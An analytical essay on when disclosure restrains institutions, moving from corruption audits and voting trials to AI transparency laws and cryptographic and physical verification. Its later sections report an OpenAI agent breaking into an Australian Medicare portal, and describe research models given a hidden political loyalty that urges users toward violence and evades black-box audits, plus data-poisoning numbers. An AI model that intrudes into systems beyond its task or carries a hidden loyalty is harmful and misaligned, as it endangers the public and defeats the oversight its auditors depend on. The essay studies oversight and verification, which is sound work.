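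If she follows her research, she will be right 75% of the time when A is the right choice and 50% of the time when B is, or 62.5% overall. If the public learns only whether the vaccine worked, then by Bayes's rule, success raises the chance that she is able from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to about 33%. Her best plan is to make success as likely as possible, so she follows her research.

If the public also learns which vaccine she chose, her reputation depends on both facts:

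- If A was right and she chose A, the chance that she is able rises to about 67%.
- If A was right and she chose B, it falls to zero, because an able official would never have done that.
- If B was right, it stays at 50% whatever she chose.

Choosing A can therefore help her and never hurts her, so she chooses it even when her research points to B. Everyone else in her position does the same. The choice is then right only half the time, and the public can no longer learn anything about their ability from it.

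Disclosing decisions does not always make experts conform. In the example, if able officials also recognised at least three-quarters of the cases in which B was right, they could follow their research even when their decisions were public. Prat also finds that revealing decisions is safer when the results are easier to observe, because experts who merely conform then risk being seen to fail. He notes that more than thirty countries with open-government rules let officials keep working papers private while a decision is pending. Sweden releases them once the government has carried out the decision.

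Prat assumes that experts are honest and want to look clever. When an official may instead be lazy or corrupt, watching her actions usually helps. His result therefore supports letting advisers argue in private for a while, but it is a poor reason to hide who gave an order or what the order was.

### Audited roads and corrupt mayors

The best field evidence on disclosure concerns corruption, because researchers can measure missing money. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages in East and Central Java (J-PAL, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*). Engineers estimated the quantity and price of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the villages' reported spending.

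Some villages, chosen at random, learned before building began that government auditors would certainly come, instead of the usual 4% chance, and would present their findings at an open village meeting. Missing spending was about 8 percentage points lower in these villages than elsewhere, where it was about 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain. Olken's additional tables, which adjust for differences between villages, give estimates from 4.6 to 7.9 points. If audits had no effect, a result this far from zero would turn up between 2% and 14% of the time, depending on the method.

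Other villages received hundreds of invitations to meetings where project officials explained their spending. According to Olken's abstract, greater participation had little effect on average. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* adds that participation reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A labourer knows whether he received his pay, but he can't see how much gravel lies under the road's surface. If he complains about the gravel, he alone makes an enemy of the village head, while everyone benefits from the better road.

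Publishing audits in Brazil changed how people voted. In 2003 the federal government began to pick towns by lottery, audit their use of federal money and send the reports to the press. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, compares towns audited before the 2004 elections with towns audited afterwards and found to have as much corruption. The lottery decided the timing, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Where auditors found two corrupt acts, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The drop was about 11 points larger in towns with a local radio station. Radio also helped mayors whose audits were clean, presumably because voters had expected them to be more corrupt.

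The lottery sometimes picked the same town twice, which let researchers measure how a first audit affected later corruption. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. This is relative to the level of corruption, so the effect is smaller than Olken's 8 percentage points. Past audits also made legal action against the town's officials about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that most of the improvement came from fear of penalties other than losing an election.

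### School grants and election leaflets

The most famous and most disputed success for disclosure comes from Uganda. In the early 1990s, Ugandan primary schools received on average only 13% of a grant that the government sent them through district offices. The government then began to publish in newspapers how much it had sent to each district, so that schools could ask where the rest had gone. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson, 2005) reports that the missing share fell from about 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001. It fell more for schools close to a newspaper outlet than for remote ones.

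Paul Hubbard, in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (2007), argues that newspapers got too much of the credit for getting more grant money to Uganda's schools. Over the same years, Uganda abolished most primary school fees, spent far more on schools and tightened its financial controls, while donors watched where the money went. Schools closer to a newspaper outlet gained more, which is some evidence that the newspapers helped, but those schools are probably also easier for inspectors to visit. The newspaper campaign seems to have helped, but nobody can say how much.

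*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), by Thad Dunning and colleagues, reports a stricter test of whether information changes votes. Independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries and completed six. Shortly before an election, each team told voters how their politicians had performed. The teams agreed on the main analysis before seeing any data, which kept them from picking out flattering results. On average, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on how people voted.

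*Norms versus Action* (Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo, 2019) describes one of these trials, held in Brazil, where the audits had hurt corrupt mayors. Voters said in a survey that they would punish an imaginary mayor for mishandling public accounts. But those who learned from a leaflet that their own mayor had done so mostly voted as before. Local concerns such as jobs and health mattered more to them.

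The trial in Benin suggests another explanation. *When Does Information Influence Voters?* (Adida et al., 2020) found that voters acted on information about their legislators only if they also heard why it mattered and knew that many others had heard it. A radio broadcast reaches a whole town at once, so listeners are more likely than people who receive a leaflet to know that others have the same information.

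### When disclosure works

These studies suggest that publication restrains an institution only if people learn of a fault, can tell who caused it, and can punish that person or persuade someone else to. Let r be the chance that the news reaches them, a the chance that they correctly attribute the fault, and s the chance that somebody then imposes a penalty. If the penalty costs the wrongdoer L, a fault that gains him G doesn't pay when

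G < r × a × s × L

Suppose r is 0.8, a is 0.5 and s is 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter anyone. Telling everyone would raise the product only to 0.125, while making punishment twice as likely would raise it to 0.2. If r, a or s is zero, publication deters nobody.

The formula explains why Olken's audits worked better than his meetings. The auditors could measure materials, which the villagers couldn't, and they reported to people who could punish. The formula treats r and s as separate, although in Benin the way the news spread also affected s.

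### What AI companies must publish

In AI, California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan, called a framework, for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they test for these risks, protect model weights and handle the dangers of internal deployment, including the risk that a model evades oversight. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

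SB 53 treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to others, so a company that keeps its best system for itself doesn't have to publish a report on it or announce that it exists. It does have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a company that carries out few assessments will have little to send. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. Thompson would presumably call this arrangement a shallow secret, because anyone can read about the summaries in the statute, but a particular unreleased model can remain a deep one.

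The law's rule on redactions comes close to Thompson's idea. A company may black out trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An inspector or a court could later compare the full and redacted versions, so a company that used the exception to hide an embarrassment would risk being caught.

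New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's text closely, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union relies more on its regulator than on the public. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act's safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce a serious risk. The code also reveals little about systems that never reach the European market.

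Unlike the American laws, the AI Act itself requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template includes a list of the web domains from which they took the most text. This list could show whether a model learned from state news sites. But Waight and colleagues found most copies of Chinese state media on other sites, so the list would miss those.

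Public plans have already given outsiders something to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its makers' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Outsiders could not have made the accusation without the published framework, but OpenAI had written that framework and claimed the right to interpret it.

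Prat's result suggests another weakness in safety frameworks. They mostly describe what a company does, and the public has few results to judge by because the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened. Companies therefore have a reason to write what people expect a careful company to write, and little reason to admit unusual doubts. Publishing incidents and near misses would show more of the consequences, which would also make the frameworks more informative.

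Voluntary disclosure is patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added companies and changed many of the questions, so the fall doesn't prove that the industry became more secretive. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects. The index scores whether companies disclose information, which is easier to assess than whether the information is true. A company could also score well while running a far more capable system that it has never mentioned.

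### The Medicare portal

A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website shows how incident reporting works in practice. The government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and messages that record what its officials knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate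 health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI therefore had much less to fear from reporting this incident than from reporting a serious one.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after finding it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first.

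OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Two weeks is a defensible time to confirm and close a security hole, and the government's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's.

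The deadlines in the AI laws would have helped with only part of this. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline, by 17 August under the European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline. These periods start only when a company learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded it. The reports would also have gone to authorities in New York, California or the EU, and the Australian government would have had to learn of the incident from them.

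This break-in probably wouldn't have been reportable in any case. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model is reportable even without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's website and hurts nobody seems to fall outside both rules. Yet a regulator would want to hear about such cases, since they may be the only warning before a harmful one.

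Once Australians knew about the break-in, they could act. The government set up a task force to investigate it and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that in early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee and described new controls on the company's agents. The documents came out in November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. The government also has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

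All of this happened because OpenAI told Australia about the break-in. The government's systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered the investigation to find out why. OpenAI had started its review after the attack on Hugging Face became public, so disclosure of that attack helped uncover this one. But a company that sees others suffer for disclosing incidents may choose to search its own records less carefully.

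Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, and outsiders would otherwise discover it 5% of the time. The company would save money on average by hiding it unless the total cost of being caught exceeded $200 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so most of that cost would have to come from courts, customers and investors. A law could also make reporting cheaper, for instance by reducing penalties for companies that come forward quickly. It would separately have to require companies to look for incidents, or they could avoid reporting by not looking.

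Services Australia's security staff could confirm the flaw in the portal by testing it, but they could not examine the billions of runs that OpenAI had searched on its own computers. OpenAI said it had found activity involving several Australian government sites, and officials concluded that the agent's visits to the sites other than the portal were normal. Readers of a published report can't tell whether OpenAI missed something in its search or left something out.

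## Checking a secret without publishing it

OpenAI could have let Australian officials check part of its account of the Medicare break-in without publishing its logs. Several methods let an institution prove something about a secret to outsiders without revealing it. These methods prove fairly narrow claims, and an institution can try to cheat at any of them.

### Sealed commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns text of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a text's SHA-256 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash.

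An institution can therefore publish a document's hash now and the document itself years later. Suppose OpenAI had published a hash of its agents' logs every evening. An inspector who received the 19 June logs in October could compute their hash and compare it with the one published on 19 June. If the two matched, nobody had altered the logs in between.

Short or predictable texts need more protection. If a sealed document contains only a date in 2026, an outsider can hash all 365 possibilities and see which one matches. The institution prevents this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and it reveals the number along with the document.

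A dishonest company could seal two assessments, rating its model safe in one and dangerous in the other, and later open whichever looked better. A public register of every commitment, with a duty to open all of them, would prevent this. The company might also claim to have lost an assessment, so the law would need to penalize failing to produce it.

Sealing would improve some existing rules with little extra work. If a company that redacts a safety document under California's SB 53 also had to publish a hash of the full version, an inspector could tell years later whether anyone had rewritten it. The company could also hash each page and publish a hash of the list of those hashes. A court could then order the company to hand over page 40 and the list, and check that page without reading the others.

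The highest Keeper of dath ilan could have sealed her reasons this way before she died. Later generations would have known that the Keepers hadn't invented a better explanation afterwards. But a hash shows only that a text is unchanged, not that it was true or complete when its author sealed it, so a log that left out the break-in would still match its hash.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to arms control. Its prototype combines sealed records of warheads with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one side show that a hidden record obeys a rule without opening it. For example, a state could prove that its warhead total was below a treaty limit without revealing where any warhead was. The prototype has run only in simulation, and inspectors would still have to check that the records matched real warheads.

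### Release after a fixed time

A government can also decide in advance when its secrets expire. Under an order President Obama signed in 2009, classified American records of permanent historical value are declassified at the end of their twenty-fifth year, "whether or not the records have been reviewed" (GovInfo's text of the order). An agency that does nothing should therefore lose its secret. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026).

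The order allows nine kinds of exemption, including for information that would identify an informant, help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or seriously harm relations with another country. Most exemptions should end after 50 years, but agencies can ask for more time. ISOO lists seven bodies that may keep certain information secret beyond 75 years, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the US Mint. The Obama White House's *21st Century Government* promised that no records could stay classified indefinitely, but LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) says that exceptions usually override the 50- and 75-year limits.

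Agencies have other ways to delay release. If records belong to a single block of files, the 25 years start from the date of the newest document, so an agency can postpone the release of old papers by adding new ones. Records without permanent historical value can stay secret until the agency destroys them.

People who don't want to wait can ask for a review of a particular document and, if the agency refuses, eventually appeal to a panel of officials. According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, which reduced the backlog by 24. About 1,200 appeals were waiting, so at that rate the panel would need about 50 years to clear them.

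The panel considered 33 documents and released 20 in full and 6 in part. This suggests that agencies withhold too much, although people probably appeal when they think they have a good case. One set, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been entirely classified and is now entirely public. LLRX complains that the panel doesn't publish its reasoning, so agencies learn little from being overruled.

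Under the 25-year rule, records of the attacks of 11 September 2001 that were created that year should lose their classification on 31 December 2026. In 2021 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, asked for a summary of the intelligence briefings that presidents received before the attacks. The summary is 7,000 words long, but the request was still on appeal four years later, according to the board's *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025). Ezra Cohen, one of the board's vice chairs, warned that the 9/11 records could be delayed at least as long as those on President Kennedy's assassination, ClearanceJobs reports. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also predicted in *Many 9/11 records should be automatically declassified next year* that the rule would not release them on time.

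AI may shorten the wait. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. A law on AI developers would need a much shorter limit than 25 years. The law could tie release to an event, for instance by requiring a developer to publish its full internal risk assessment six months after it stops using a model. It would also need a final deadline for release, or a company could keep the assessment secret by continuing to use the model.

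### Matching a warhead to a template

Some secrets, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, should never become public. But under a disarmament treaty, inspectors need to confirm that the object a state is about to dismantle is a real warhead and not a dummy. An ordinary scan would let them check, but it would also show them how to build a warhead.

Researchers at Princeton found a way to confirm a match without revealing the design, based on a protocol that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014. The inspected state, called the host, supplies a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. As *ZKPs* (2020) explains, the host also prepares films that carry a negative image of the template. The inspector cannot look at the films beforehand. When radiation passes through a matching object onto one of them, the positive image cancels the negative and the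 film comes out flat grey.

Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 particles reach a certain spot on the film. The host has already put the equivalent of 700 there, so the final count is 1,000. The host prepares every other spot to reach the same total, so the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If a dummy let 450 particles through at that spot, the count would be 1,150. A count of 1,000 usually varies by only about 32 either way, so the extra 150 would stand out.

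The host could try to cheat by preparing a special film to suit the dummy. To prevent this, it must seal two films before the inspector tosses a coin to decide which one goes behind the template and which behind the object on test. If the films differ, there is a 50% chance that they end up behind the wrong objects and show a pattern. If the host has to repeat this with new films, its chance of getting away with it after k rounds is

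(1/2)^k

After ten rounds, that is about one in a thousand.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experimental version, which the team tested on metal cubes instead of warheads. Its weak point is the template, because if the host supplied a dummy as the template, every matching dummy would pass. The inspector could reduce this risk by choosing the template from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm many of those with dummies.

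### Records of AI computing

An AI model is a file, so a hash can show whether two copies are identical. It is much harder to learn how a developer made the model, or whether the developer is secretly training another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers what outsiders might want to verify, including where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic.

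An inspector can use simple records of how many chips a site has to estimate the largest model it could have trained. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The site then performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 covers a model. A developer could cheat by hiding chips or dividing the work among several sites.

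*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, so that a developer would have to defeat more than one. Some would rely on the chips, and others on equipment around them or on people, including whistleblowers. For example, inspectors could monitor the network between the chips, because large training runs usually need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Sensors could also measure a site's electricity use, which is hard to fake.

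Secure hardware could provide more specific evidence. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a statement that it ran a model with a particular hash and got particular answers. An army could use such statements to confirm that it was using the model auditors had tested, and that its supplier had not substituted a more obedient one. But anyone who obtained the key could forge the statements, so the army would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and any government able to pressure it.

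Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would seal a record of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors would pick some intervals at random, run them again on trusted computers and compare the results. If the developer had falsified a share f of the intervals, the chance of catching it with k checks is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 checks would catch it about 95% of the time. If it had falsified only one interval in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. This is a serious weakness because giving a finished model a secret loyalty may take very little computation, which the developer could do on a few unmonitored chips after the recorded training had ended.

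Some parts of a system for verifying AI training runs exist as of 2026. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign statements about the software they run, which helps customers protect private data on rented computers. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system that could verify a frontier training run even if the developer were determined to cheat, and no treaty requires one.

### Looking for a planted loyalty

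Auditors can also examine the finished model. Researchers test how well this works by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this with four teams. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that this access helps auditors.

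Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular politician. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such conversations, but in at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

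They then tried five ways of drawing out the loyalty through conversation alone. When the auditor didn't know whom the model served, all of the more than 3,000 attempts failed, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew whom the model served, the best method worked in 17% of attempts on one model.

That rate is useful because an auditor can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 98% chance of at least one success. Auditors can also guess whom a plotter's system would serve, since only a few people could plausibly use one to take power. But the loyalty was harder to expose when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with more ordinary data. In the most diluted version, no method worked even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

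To test every combination of 50 possible people and 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to compare the results with those for other people or with a model that hasn't been trained to be loyal. In one set of tests, the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal.

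Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI system rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they looked. When 1/8 of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted ones. When 1/32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. The samples are tiny, but a single suspicious conversation might be enough to start an investigation.

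Real training data would be much harder to check. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a simple hidden trigger. If 250 documents were hidden among 10 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of including one. The monitor would therefore have to read everything, and if it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless documents, people would have to examine about 200,000 false alarms. A complicated loyalty probably needs more planted examples than a simple trigger, which would make them easier to find, but a skilled saboteur could make the examples look innocent.

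These were small models with fairly crude loyalties, so we can't infer from the results how an audit of a frontier model would go. The results do suggest that auditors need the training data and the model's internals, which an embedded evaluator might get but an ordinary customer would not. Auditors also have to know that the company trained the model on the data it gives them. A record sealed before training, combined with repeating some of the training, could help establish that.

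### What the Keepers' bets prove

Outsiders can inspect only the prices at which dath ilan's Keepers trade in prediction markets. If the Keepers push a price from 60% to 90%, they may know something, or they may want people to believe something false. The trade looks the same either way, so an outsider can't tell which it was from a single price.

A long record is more informative. Suppose other traders put the chance of each of 100 events at 60%, and the Keepers raise it to 90%. We can score each price by squaring its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of these squares is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If 90 of the events happen, the Keepers' prices score 0.09 and the other traders' prices score 0.18. If only 60 happen, the Keepers' prices score 0.33 and the other traders' prices score 0.24.

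This doesn't require a very long wait. If 18 of the first 20 events happen, that result is about 92 times as likely with a true rate of 90% as with a rate of 60%. The public could become fairly confident that the Keepers knew something without learning any of their secrets.

But the Keepers could trade honestly on 99 questions and lie on the one where a lie would keep them in power. Their score would hardly change. They might also bring about what they predict. For example, they could bet that a troublesome legislator will resign and then blackmail him into resigning. A group with a lot of hidden power would have an excellent record that showed its power as much as its knowledge.

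People who push a market price in the wrong direction normally lose money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 10% chance. If the Keepers buy a million contracts at an average price of 50 cents to make the event look likely, they lose $400,000 on average. A secret government could easily afford that. Other traders could profit by betting against the Keepers, which would bring the price back down, but dath ilan labels the markets in which Keepers may trade. People who see the label will tend to assume that the Keepers know something and leave the price alone.

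Civilization could test some of the Keepers' warnings by ignoring them in randomly chosen places. For example, Governance could teach children more computer science, despite the Keepers' warning, in fifty towns picked by lottery, then see whether people there later regretted it. This would be reckless for warnings about dangers that might destroy the world, and the public most needs to trust the Keepers about those dangers.

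### Acting on a failed check

If a warhead fails its inspection, the inspector reports to a government that has missiles of its own and can leave the treaty. Few other checks have that kind of backing. In January 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board called for enforceable deadlines for reviewing all the remaining records on the September 11 attacks (PIDB, 2026), but the board can only advise. The appeals panel can order an agency to declassify a record, but the president can overrule the panel if the head of the agency appeals.

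The same is true of AI. If a company's logs don't match their published hash, an inspector can prove that somebody changed them, but she needs a court or a regulator to do anything about it. An auditor who finds a secret loyalty in a system the army already uses has to persuade officers to switch it off. By then they may depend on the system, and it may be advising them on whether to believe the auditor. The army therefore needs the audit before it buys the system.
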